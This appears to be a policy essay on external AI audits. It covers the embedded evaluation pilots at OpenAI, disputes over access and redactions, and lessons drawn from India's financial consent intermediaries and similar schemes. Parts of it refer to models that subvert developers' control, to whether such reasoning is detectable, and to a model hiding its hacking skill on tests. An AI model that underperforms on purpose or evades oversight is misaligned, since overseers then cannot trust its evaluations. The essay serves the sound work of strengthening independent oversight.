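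Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so OpenAI can request the redaction of almost any evidence it would rather withhold. Apollo's terms are a little better, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a passage can be both confidential and unfavourable. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

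If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process isn't enough, it can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models under any circumstances. These unreleased models are a large part of the reason for embedding auditors, because nobody outside the company can test them. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so they will at least reach someone outside OpenAI's management.

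### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee sees those messages every day and can ask almost any colleague a question. Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps assessors find out what they have missed.

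OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but considers it well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the programme meets its commitments under the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises from September, but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge.

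A limited first phase is a reasonable way to begin, because the assessors have to learn how a very large organisation works and OpenAI has to find out which of its worries about leaks are justified. Transluce's six weeks, even with the Christmas holidays in the middle, also compare well with the one week that evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Altman promised "employee-like" access, not a pilot, and that standard was poor from the start because employees differ greatly in what they may see. An engineer on one project may know nothing about another project's training data. As with "grey-box access", a detailed list of what assessors may see would be harder to misunderstand.

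### Publishing the limits of one's own access

Evaluators have responded to these restrictions by insisting on the right to describe them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Transluce will also report how its access affected its conclusions, and will go further than Apollo by disclosing which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

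Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare audits of different companies and see whether one developer regularly offered worse conditions than the others. A shared minimum might also help evaluators negotiate. A developer can easily replace one small nonprofit that asks for better terms, but would find it harder to replace the entire field. This depends on evaluators turning down bad terms, and developers don't have to accept the standard.

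An audit is more useful when it discloses its limits. If Transluce disclosed that it had asked for 30 internal tests and received 10, readers would know to treat a favourable conclusion with caution, though they still wouldn't know what was in the other 20. Disclosure also works better for refusals than for things the auditor never knew to request, which is another reason informal conversations with employees matter.

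Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. An evaluator whose future access is unsettled also has a good reason not to complain in public, even though it has the right to.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by what it saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.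 The talks were continuing as of December 5.

The two statements may be partly compatible, since Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access. Apollo may have complained too early if OpenAI plans to widen the access later, but "initial" is misleading if it doesn't. The published terms can't settle this, because they provide for access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data without specifying how many models or how much data. They show that OpenAI divided the work into stages, and that even the first stage was supposed to include several kinds of material, such as monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged.

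A narrow scope isn't always a problem. METR's first assessment also covers a single training run, but METR is only asking about that run. Apollo set out to assess four much broader claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, that reasoning would be detectable.

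Evidence from one part of one model's training bears mainly on the first claim. Apollo could disprove that claim by finding that this part rewarded subversion, but finding nothing would not confirm it, because the rest of the training could still have rewarded subversion. Apollo can hardly check the third claim, about what models did during internal use, without records of that use.

In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and said it was less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

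No outside body could rule on what the agreement meant, so Apollo could accept OpenAI's reading, keep arguing in private or go public. Chen's reply shows that OpenAI considered the public statement improper pressure. It probably was pressure, but an auditor whose access depends entirely on the developer's goodwill has few other ways to contest the developer's reading.

### Who does the intermediary's jobs?

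An access intermediary could decide who qualifies, obtain or check permission, provide access securely, keep records, and hear disputes. Today, the developer does almost all of this.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. Assessors need the developer's permission for their initial access and for any further access they want. No one but the developer has the authority to confirm whether a request falls within the agreement, which is the central question in the Apollo dispute.

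OpenAI also provides the devices, the workspace and the computing. This is the job a developer has the best reason to keep, because sending an unreleased model to another organisation would give thieves one more place to steal it from. An intermediary would need excellent security before it made sense to hand this job over.

Assessors help keep the record, since Transluce will publish its own account of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but disputes stay within OpenAI and the foundation behind it. The Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing to an intermediary in any of these arrangements. It will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so unlike readers, it can compare that report with the public version and judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment. But Transluce does not say whether the committee can overrule OpenAI's executives,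 and the committee's members sit on the board of OpenAI's foundation. To be a real intermediary, the committee would need the power to restore a redacted passage or grant a refused request, and members who don't answer to OpenAI.

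## How do consent intermediaries in finance work, and how well?

Banks have commercial reasons to keep customer records private. An account history helps a bank decide how much to lend, and a rival that sees it can make the customer a better offer. Yet Indian banks now send these records to other institutions, including rivals, every day. The customer decides who receives them, and an account aggregator obtains the customer's consent and transfers the data. Unlike frontier AI developers, Indian banks have had to give up several of the jobs an intermediary can do.

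### One loan application

Legal Wires' *The Account Aggregator Revolution* gives the example of a small business owner who wants to borrow 500,000 rupees. The lender asks for bank statements, tax returns, insurance policies and mutual fund statements, and the owner spends a week collecting them on paper from four institutions. The lender takes three more weeks to check them, finds discrepancies and asks for more. The whole process takes two months, which the account aggregator system is meant to cut to five minutes.

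The lender sends an account aggregator a request stating which data it needs. The aggregator puts the terms into a consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of what the customer is agreeing to. India's central bank lists the required contents in its Directions for account aggregators (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). For this loan, the artefact might look as follows.

| Required field | Example |
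|---|---|
| Customer | The business owner, with contact details if they wish |
| Information requested | Six months of statements from one bank account |
| Purpose | Deciding on a working capital loan |
| Recipient | The lender |
| Notification address | A web address that gets a message each time someone uses the artefact |
| Dates and signature | Created on 1 June, expires on 30 June; the aggregator's name and digital signature |

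Legal Wires adds that the artefact states whether the lender may fetch the data once or repeatedly, and how long it may keep the data.

The aggregator must tell the owner all of this before they agree, and explain their right to complain to the authorities. It then presents the artefact to the owner's bank. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the request fits its dates and permitted use, and that the aggregator is genuine. If so, the bank has to share the data, even if the lender is a competitor or the bank thinks the loan is a bad idea.

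The bank digitally signs the data so that the lender can detect tampering, and sends it encrypted. The aggregator confirms the lender's identity and passes the data on. The Directions require the bank to respond in real time. Tax returns arrive the same way from the national sales tax network, which the central bank added to the system in November 2022.

The owner can later revoke all or part of the consent, for instance by stopping access to one account but not another. The aggregator then sends the bank a new artefact with the revised terms, which prevents further transfers. It's less clear whether the lender must delete the statements it already has. Legal Wires says it must, but the Reserve Bank of India's Directions contain no such duty. They only forbid the lender to use or disclose the data in ways the artefact doesn't allow.

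Each step leaves a record. The bank logs every request and its response, and sends the log to the aggregator. The aggregator must let the owner see which consents they have given and which institutions have received their data. If the owner later denies giving consent, the bank and the aggregator both have records to check.

### Why the aggregator cannot read the data

NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a discussion paper from the Indian government's policy think tank, describes companies of this kind as "data blind". The bank encrypts the data before sending it, and the aggregator carries it to the lender without decrypting it. The Directions require only secure transfer. The encryption requirement comes from technical specifications written by ReBIT, the central bank's technology company.

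Other rules limit what an aggregator could gain by cheating. It may not store customers' financial information, ask for their passwords or run any other business, and it never owns the data. It therefore has no database of financial information to sell, and a thief who broke in should find consent records but no bank statements.

Blindness also eases OpenMined's worry that an expert intermediary will probably have its own interests, because an account aggregator only checks identities and permissions and so needs little expertise. But the aggregator can't tell whether the bank has sent the right data. If the aggregator's statement differs from the bank's books, the Directions treat the books as correct. That rule is sensible for account balances, which the customer can usually check, but it assumes the bank is honest.

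The central bank decides who may be an aggregator. An applicant must be a company with at least 20 million rupees of its own funds, suitable owners and managers, and a plan for a robust computer system. If the central bank approves the plan, the company must build the system within 12 months to receive its licence. An outside auditor must then examine the system at least once every two years and report to the central bank. The central bank can also send its own inspectors at any time or cancel the licence.

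An institution may receive data through an aggregator only if it is registered with one of five financial authorities, which cover banking, securities, insurance, pensions and tax. A customer with a complaint goes first to the aggregator, which has a month to resolve it. The customer can then appeal to the central bank.

### Five years of results

The central bank created the aggregator licence in 2016, and the system opened to the public in September 2021. The main figures on its use come from Sahamati, an association of the participating companies, which the central bank recognised as the industry's self-regulator in June 2026. Even the finance ministry's web page on the system, the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, takes its numbers from Sahamati.

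Sahamati's newsletter, *Varta* (2026), reports that institutions had made about 1,972 million consent requests by June 2026. About 493 million, or one in four, had ended in a fulfilled consent, which presumably means the customer agreed and the data arrived. There were 17 aggregators, 176 institutions supplying data and 1,076 receiving it.

Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents*, a press release from 2 September 2026, reports that lenders using the system made 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees in the year to March 2026, an average of about 104,000 rupees each. These made up 8.4% of India's retail and small-business lending by value and 11.8% by number of loans. People who had never borrowed from a formal lender took out 18.2% of the loans made through the system.

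This is rapid growth for a five-year-old system, but it doesn't show how many of these borrowers would otherwise have gone without a loan. Many could presumably have sent the lender paper statements. The published figures are also inconsistent. The press release gives 37.6 million as the total for all financial products and services that the system helped deliver that year, which would make loans about 98% of the total. The June newsletter gives the same 37.6 million for the capital markets and insurance industries alone.

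Sahamati does not explain why three-quarters of requests went unfulfilled. Some customers probably refused, and others must have given up partway through. Lenders may have sent several requests for one application, and some banks' systems may have failed to respond. Which cause is most common matters a great deal, because a customer who refuses an intrusive request is using the system as intended, while a bank that doesn't answer is breaking the rules.

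Sahamati's monitoring service is some indirect evidence that banks' systems don't always respond reliably. The service compares how well each data provider's interface is working and alerts aggregators to the weak ones, which would hardly be necessary if they all worked well. The published totals don't show how many requests failed for this reason, or whether the rate has improved since 2021. Sahamati could make this clear by publishing separate counts of refusals, abandoned requests and technical failures.

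### Institutions that took data but gave none

Some institutions joined only to receive data. In an October 2023 circular quoted by Legal Wires, the central bank observed that certain companies are collecting financial information from others "but are not providing the financial information held by them". A bank that did this could study its rivals' customers without sharing its own customers' records.

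The central bank responded by making membership reciprocal. Any institution it regulates that joins to receive data must also join as a provider if it holds the kinds of information the system covers. NITI Aayog had listed reciprocity among the system's guiding principles in 2020, but institutions adopted it only once a rule required it.

Recipients still outnumber providers by about six to one. Between the end of March and June 2026, the number of recipients rose from 989 to 1,076, while the number of providers fell from 179 to 176. A lender that takes no deposits may have nothing to contribute, because the Directions' list of shareable information covers deposits, investments, insurance, pensions and sales tax returns, but not loans. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that institutions are evading the rule.

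### Britain and the United States

In Britain's open banking system, customers confirm consent directly with their bank, so no separate company is needed to carry it. In 2017, the competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to open standard interfaces, through which companies approved by the Financial Conduct Authority can read a customer's account data or start a payment if the customer agrees. A customer who connects a budgeting app, for example, logs in with the bank and confirms the permission there, so the app never sees the password.

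NITI Aayog argued in 2020 that Britain had not managed to do this at scale, partly because regulators and companies had conflicting incentives and partly because the banks had not adopted a shared technical design. This criticism is six years old and came from an agency promoting a different system, so it is weak evidence about how open banking works today.

In the United States, data sharing became common before detailed rules for it existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) estimates that at least 100 million consumers had given a third party access to their financial data by 2024. Companies called data aggregators, such as Plaid, usually connect the customer's bank to the app. Many use an interface the bank provides, but some use screen scraping, in which the customer hands over a password and software logs in and copies the account information.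 India's rules forbid aggregators from asking for passwords.

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives Americans a right to electronic copies of their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule to implement it until October 2024. The rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies, to share 24 months of transactions for free with the customer or an authorised third party. The third party could use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service the customer had requested.

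One bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB told the court that the rule was unlawful, but two months later it decided to rewrite the rule instead of withdrawing it. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) invited comments on four issues, including who may request data on a consumer's behalf and how to handle fees.

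Fees have caused the loudest argument. Banks say that secure interfaces are expensive and that the companies using them should pay a share of the cost. JPMorgan Chase reportedly told data aggregators that it would start charging, with the highest fees for companies that focus on payments. Financial technology groups replied that the law forbids such fees and that charging them would reduce competition. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced an agreement that included a "pricing structure", but did not publish the prices.

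It seems fair for banks to recover their costs, but a bank that can charge whatever it likes for data can keep competitors out and make a right to that data less valuable. JPMorgan earns fees when customers pay by card, and loses them when an app takes payment straight from a bank account. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the higher fees for payment companies may reflect a wish to discourage such payments.

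The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite* describes reports that the CFPB had dropped a plan to issue an interim rule without first seeking public comment. By early August, the bureau had sent a proposed rewrite, not yet public, to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) cites a law firm's June report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge for data requests beyond a set number of free ones.

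The White House review normally takes up to 90 days, and a period of public comment follows, so a final rule was unlikely before 2027. Even a final rule may not settle the matter, because experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

### Broad and hurried consent

All three systems depend on the customer's agreement, which customers may give without much thought. Someone who urgently needs a loan is likely to approve whatever the lender asks for. The Indian artefact must state a purpose, but the Directions set no test of whether the lender needs all the data it requests for that purpose. A lender could ask for two years of statements when six months would do, and the aggregator would have no obvious ground to object.

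One approval can also lead to many transfers. Sahamati counts about 295 million data shares a month but only 19 million newly fulfilled consents, or roughly 15 shares per consent. Part of the difference may come from consents that cover several accounts. But Legal Wires also describes lenders using recurring consent to check on borrowers every month or quarter, long after approving the loan. In the United States, JPMorgan similarly complained that many data requests came from permissions customers had given once, when they opened an account.

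India's designers anticipated some of these problems, and NITI Aayog wrote in 2020 that tools to prevent excessive or uninformed consent were still being developed. Customers can now revoke consent in part and look up what they have agreed to, which helps those who remember to check. In June 2026, the central bank issued rules on how financial companies sell products. According to Vinod Kothari Consultants' *From Consent to Compensation* (2026), they require explicit consent, easy withdrawal and checks for dark patterns, which are screen designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. Because the rules cover sales practices in general, they may improve the lender's side of the process without changing what the aggregator does.

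### What happens after the data arrives

Even a careful customer can't see what a recipient does with the data. An account aggregator can show that a lender received six months of statements on a certain day, but not whether the lender later used them to advertise insurance. The consent artefact forbids this use unless the customer agreed to it, but nothing in the system would detect a violation.

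Outside audits may not detect it either. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. Facebook was already under a government order to undergo regular outside audits, but those audits missed the harvesting. A company may not even know how it uses data itself. According to an estimate in a leaked Facebook memo, tracking all the uses of personal data inside the company would take five years and hundreds of person-years of programming.

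Liao and colleagues propose OTrace, a protocol that gives each customer a traceability agent, a service that collects declarations from every company handling the customer's data. Suppose a customer connects a budgeting app to a bank account. The customer agrees terms with both companies and introduces them to the agent. The bank and the app each declare what data they will share, for what purposes, and how long the app may keep it. Both file another declaration each time the app downloads data, but only the app files one when it analyses the data.

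The agent compares the bank's declarations with the app's. If the bank reports twelve downloads and the app reports ten, the agent can flag the two that are missing. The customer also sends any deletion request through the agent, so the agent knows whether the app has replied, though a reply doesn't prove that the app has erased every copy.

This cross-checking doesn't work for what the app does internally, because no other company sees it. If the app uses the data for advertising and declares nothing, the agent has no second entry to compare. Here Liao and colleagues rely on the law. An American company that promises customers a complete record and then leaves something out may be guilty of deception, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against it. Liao and colleagues call this "covert-accountability", meaning that a company can cheat but risks exposure and punishment.

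OTrace therefore solves only part of the problem. It makes hidden misuse easier to punish, because the company has broken a specific promise to disclose it, but someone still has to discover the misuse. Specialised hardware could force a recipient to process data only in permitted ways, but Liao and colleagues consider this too expensive and complicated for ordinary use.

The protocol is also much weaker if the bank is dishonest, because the bank and the app could both leave out the same download without the agent noticing. Liao and colleagues think it reasonable to trust banks because they are closely supervised, but accept that other data holders may not deserve the same trust. The agent must also be trustworthy. A profit-making agent might put its own interests first, so they suggest a legal duty of loyalty to the customer, like the one doctors and lawyers have. They presented OTrace as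 work in progress in March 2025, and their case for it rests on analysis of the design, not on a trial with real companies.

### What made sharing work

The most important feature of the Indian system is probably the bank's legal duty to share. Without it, banks would have good commercial reasons to refuse, as the institutions that took data and gave none showed. Sharing reached 100 million people in the United States before the section 1033 rule existed, but customers there could give an app their passwords without the bank's approval, so banks had less to gain by refusing. As banks move customers from passwords to interfaces that the banks control, the law and the price of access matter more.

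Standard formats make the duty practical. In June 2026, India had 176 providers and 1,076 recipients, which makes about 189,000 possible pairs. If each pair had to negotiate a contract and build a connection, most would never exchange data. With ReBIT's specifications, an institution can follow one standard and exchange data with all the others. Financial records are also fairly uniform, which helps. A bank statement is mostly a list of dates, amounts and balances, and a lender can use one from any bank.

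Licensing means a bank doesn't have to investigate every company that asks for data. It can check that the aggregator is genuine and rely on a regulator to supervise the aggregator and the recipient. The consent artefact is only a set of instructions, but this supervision gives it force, because a lender that ignored the instructions might have to answer to an authority with power over its whole business.

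Liability is less settled. India's Directions assign each party a duty at each step, and the logs and signatures should help show who failed in theirs, but the Directions don't say who must compensate a customer if a lender leaks the data. The American rule also left liability to existing law, and some critics objected to the lack of clear rules. Banks have reason to worry, because a customer whose data leaks from a little-known app may well blame the bank that supplied it. India's system passed 500 million consents without settling the question, so a system can start without a full division of liability. A large leak would be a much harder test, since the bank, the aggregator and the lender would each have a reason to say another should pay.

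## Does the financial consent model fit AI audits?

Most of the parties to an Indian bank data transfer have a rough counterpart in an AI audit, but in the audit one company fills the roles of both customer and bank. The pairings in the table below are inferred from how the two arrangements work, not taken from a published proposal.

| In finance | Nearest counterpart in an audit | How well it fits |
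|---|---|---|
| The customer, whom the records describe and who decides whether to share them | The developer, whose model and conduct the auditor examines | Badly: the customer usually wants the transfer, while the developer may gain by refusing |
| The bank, which holds the records and must share them | The developer again | Well as the holder, badly otherwise, because a developer can usually refuse |
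| The lender, which uses the records to judge the customer | The auditor | Fairly well, but a lender can turn down the loan and an auditor has nothing similar to withhold |
| The account aggregator, which checks and carries permission without reading the data | Nobody; the developer does most of this work | An intermediary could do it, but would need more expertise to settle disputes |
| The consent artefact | The contract between auditor and developer | Partly: the contract covers similar ground, but in negotiated prose that a machine can't act on |
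| The regulators that supervise everyone involved | Nobody, where access rests on a private contract | Badly |

### Whose consent counts

The business owner in the loan example could refuse to share their bank statements, but then they would not get the loan. The arrangement works largely because the person who can refuse has a good reason to agree.

In an AI audit, the developer holds the material and is also under examination. An intermediary modelled on the account aggregator wouldn't help much with this conflict of interest. It could relay the auditor's requests quickly and in a standard format, but the developer could still refuse them.

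Developers sometimes agree to audits, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and a favorable report from a respected auditor is worth having. In theory this puts pressure on other developers, since one that refuses looks as if it has something to hide. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because a developer with a safe model also has trade secrets to protect, and outsiders probably never hear of most refusals. An intermediary that published every refused request would add a little to the pressure.

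An auditor has no loan to withhold, but an insurer could decline to cover a developer, or a government department could decline to buy its model, unless an independent auditor had examined the model. The developer would then be in much the same position as the business owner, and the financial consent model would fit far better, although the developer could still look for an insurer with less demanding requirements.

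The alternative is to take the decision away from the developer, but it isn't obvious who should have it instead. A bank customer has a strong claim to decide who sees their records because the records are about them, and nobody outside the company has that sort of claim to a model's weights. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and the patients it treats both have an interest in whether the model works, but it's hard to see why either should control access to the developer's secrets.

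A legislature could give a public body the power to approve audits. The developer would then take the bank's place and have a duty to comply, and the artefact would record an authorisation. This would no longer be a consent system, but it would keep most of what makes the Indian system work, including the standard requests, licensed recipients and logs.

### Consent intermediaries outside finance

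Experience outside banking suggests that even a legal right to share data achieves little when the data holder can delay. British law gives people a right to move their personal data between companies, and intermediaries offer to do this for them. In 2025 the government asked how well these services were working and received 59 full replies from intermediaries, data holders, law firms, universities and others.

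Its summary, the UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025), reports that companies often seemed to make such requests difficult on purpose. They demanded disproportionate amounts of information or wrote restrictive terms of service. Many offered only a slow download in a non-standard format that customers could not easily pass on to a new provider. The companies replied that they have to check that requests are genuine, and respondents agreed that there is no formal way to do this.

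Evidence from 59 volunteers, some with a business to promote, isn't enough to show how common deliberate obstruction is. But the companies' defence and the complaint against them may both be correct, because a company can have good reason to make a security check and also use it to delay. An AI developer that screens its auditors for security risks could use the screening in the same way.

The law is also unclear on whether people can delegate the right to move their data to an intermediary, and companies have cited this ambiguity when rejecting requests. In June 2026, the UK government's *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) invited comments on seven options. Ministers could amend data protection law, regulate the intermediaries, or make the largest digital companies provide standard interfaces. The gentler options were a voluntary approval scheme, a code of practice from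 the regulator, one from the industry, and new guidance.

One version of the second option comes closest to India's system. It would authorise intermediaries and could also require companies to process their requests. The government thought this might go beyond what the evidence justified and could burden a young industry. But it conceded that the regulator's earlier guidance had not changed companies' behaviour as intended, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that a voluntary standard will open AI developers to auditors.

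Under the European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022, an intermediary must register by notifying a public authority before it starts work, and can display an official logo if the authority confirms that it follows the rules. The register helps a company recognise a legitimate intermediary but doesn't oblige the company to share anything with it. In November 2025, the EU proposed making registration voluntary and letting a business offer intermediary services without setting up a separate legal entity. That separation would be worth keeping for AI audits, because a cloud company that sold computing to developers, for example, would have a conflict of interest if the same business also arranged their audits.

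Other countries have extended consent-based sharing beyond banking. Australia's scheme also covers energy, and South Korea's began with healthcare and communications. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires seven large technology companies to give users free and continuous access to the data they generate. Some of these companies offer the same tools in Britain, although no law there requires it, so British intermediaries depend on interfaces that the companies could switch off at any time. Auditors of frontier models depend on developers in much the same way.

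### People in the training data and chat logs

A developer can consent to an auditor seeing its own secrets, but it can't really consent for the people whose writing is in its training data or whose conversations are in its logs. These people are more like the bank's customer than the developer is, because the records are about them.

Two British organisations already investigate companies by using people's legal right to a copy of their own data. According to the UK government, Worker Info Exchange has submitted thousands of requests for the data that companies hold on gig workers, who can use it to challenge unfair automated decisions. The Open Rights Group has coordinated requests to investigate political profiling. These requests are in effect small audits, and because of this right they don't depend on the company's goodwill.

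An auditor could study a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users in the same way, by asking them to donate their conversations. The auditor could see how the model behaved in real use, which is often what matters, but would learn nothing about its internals. But conversations mention other people, who haven't consented. Respondents to the British government also warned that personal data can be hard to separate from trade secrets. A developer might object that a rival could train a model on thousands of donated conversations.

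The larger problem is that people who consent may differ from those who don't. iSPIRT, the Indian technology think tank that conceived DEPA (the framework behind the account aggregators), gives an example in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*. Hospitals had to obtain each patient's consent for a national stroke registry in Canada. Among the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others.

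The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study in April 2004. Sunnybrook, lead researcher Jack Tu's hospital, explains that some patients died or went home before consenting, and that others could not consent because they didn't understand the language. *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry*, a follow-up study of the same registry, counted these cases. Staff approached 70% of eligible patients. Of those, 17% refused and another 11% did not take part because of language or communication difficulties.

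Out of every 100 patients, about 50 took part, 30 were never asked, about 12 refused, and about 8 had trouble communicating. Refusals therefore account for only about a quarter of the missing patients. If half the patients took part, the overall death rate was about 14%, and a researcher who used only the consenting patients would have estimated half that. Part of this gap was unavoidable, since a patient who died before anyone asked could not have consented.

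iSPIRT argues that a strict consent rule would similarly leave India's poorest patients out of medical AI. The registry supports that worry, but it doesn't show that patients should have no say. If the hospitals had included everyone except those who objected, they would have kept the patients who died early and lost only the 12 or so who refused. Privacy advocates were less supportive of Tu's conclusions than researchers were, according to Sunnybrook, and this kind of compromise might have satisfied some of them.

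Individual consent is even less practical for training data, because a developer usually can't identify or contact everyone who wrote the text. It could also defeat the purpose of the audit. An auditor checking whether a developer trained its model on private medical records needs to find the records of people who never agreed to their use. A search limited to data whose owners had consented to it would probably miss those records. Audits therefore have to protect privacy in other ways, such as vetting the auditor, hiding names and reviewing results before releasing them.

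### Standard records and bespoke access

Audit material is far less uniform than bank statements. A model's activations mean little to someone who doesn't know how the developer built the model, and one developer's incident reports may look nothing like another's. Requests for this material would be much easier to standardise than the material itself. Every request could state who wants access, to which version of a model and for how long, and who settles disputes.

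The scale is also very different. India's shared system saves about 189,000 possible pairs of institutions from having to negotiate separately, while six developers and 20 auditors could form only 120 pairs. A shared system for audits would therefore save fewer negotiations and spread its cost over fewer audits. But an expert could read every audit request, which nobody could do for the millions of consents that Indian customers give each month, so an audit intermediary would probably work more like a small tribunal with a good computer system than like a payment network.

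Another difference is that the right to revoke consent, one of a bank customer's main protections, does little for a developer worried about leaks. After a customer revokes consent, the statements the lender already has become less informative every month. But an auditor can't unlearn how a developer trains its models, and a rival might still pay a great deal to know.

Giving developers the right to revoke access at will would also be dangerous, because they could end an audit as soon as the auditor found something. It makes more sense to protect developers at the start, by limiting what the auditor can see and take away, and to allow an audit to end early only for a narrow reason such as a security breach.

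### A sample access artefact

An access artefact for an audit would be a signed, machine-readable record of these limits. The example below is for an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding its hacking skill. The figures are invented.

| Field | Example | Could a machine enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Four named employees of an approved evaluator | Yes, by controlling who logs in; it can't judge their independence |
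| Model version | One checkpoint, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights | Yes, but it can't tell whether this is the version the developer's staff use |
| Purpose | To find out whether the model underperforms on hacking tests | No |
| Permitted operations | 50,000 questions; fine-tuning on up to 200 solved problems; the activations of one hidden layer; no copying of weights | Largely, if all the work takes place on a controlled system |
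| Documents | The developer's own hacking tests; a list of dangerous topics in the training data | It can confirm delivery, but not that the documents are complete or honest |
| Compute | 2,000 hours on specified chips, at the developer's expense | Yes |
| Expiry | 30 working days after the first successful login | Yes |
| Early end | Only for a security breach, with review by the appeal panel | It can cut off access, but can't judge the reason |
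| Output rule | Test scores leave automatically; a reviewer reads everything else within three days and may remove trade secrets, but not unfavourable findings | It can enforce the format of the scores; a person has to judge the rest |
| Log | Every login and command, sent to the intermediary at once and to the developer after the audit | Yes, for what happens on the system, but not for conversations |
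| Appeal | The developer gives reasons for a refusal within two days; an independent panel rules within five | Only the deadlines |

Some of these details guard against tricks by the developer. If the 30 days began at signing, a developer could use up a week by being slow to create accounts. The developer has to wait for the log so that it can't prepare its answers during the audit. In the meantime, the intermediary can watch for security problems.

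A machine can enforce the fields that involve counting or matching, such as the number of questions or the fingerprint of the weights. It can't decide whether a document is complete, or whether a deleted paragraph contained a trade secret or just something embarrassing, and these are the questions developers and auditors are most likely to argue about. An artefact could still prevent some disputes. If Apollo Research and OpenAI had signed a list of model versions and training stages, with a date for each, anyone could have looked up how much access Apollo was supposed to get.

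The artefact's precision could also be a nuisance. Auditors don't know in advance what they will find, and one who noticed something odd in a layer the artefact didn't list would need a new permission. Unless the panel approved small changes quickly, perhaps within a day, auditors would ask for far too much access at the start, as some lenders may do with bank statements.

### How India's designers moved beyond consent

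NITI Aayog wrote in 2020 that consent "cannot be the only backstop to prevent data misuse", and India's designers have since built systems that restrict what a recipient can do with data after it arrives. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes one such system already in use. The recipient's program runs on the data inside a clean room, a controlled computing environment where several parties can use their data or models together without revealing them to each other.

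The first deployment connects a large commercial bank with a financial technology company that wants to know whether its customers already have accounts at the bank. Normally, the company would send the bank each customer's phone number and tax number, and the bank would then be responsible for protecting that data. In the new system, the bank loads its customer list into the clean room, and the company sends the customer's encrypted details there.

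The clean room can't decrypt these details by itself. A nonprofit called Samyog runs the service that controls the keys. The service releases a key only after attestation, cryptographic proof that the clean room is running approved code on genuine secure hardware. The software then looks for a match, returns a yes or no to the company, and keeps nothing. The bank never sees the details, even if it owns the computers, and Samyog's administrators can't access the keys.

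iSPIRT reports more than 2 million of these checks in the first two weeks, 99% of them in under a tenth of a second. The system is clearly fast enough for everyday banking. But looking someone up in a list is about the simplest task one could give it, and the answer always has the same form.

Some audit questions are nearly this simple. An auditor might want to know whether a developer trained its model on the questions in a public test, and a clean room could compare the training data with the test questions and report the number of matches. Looking for a hidden objective in a model is much less predictable, because the auditor has to follow up on strange results and can't specify the form of the answer beforehand. A clean room that returned only answers in a fixed form would be of little use in that search.

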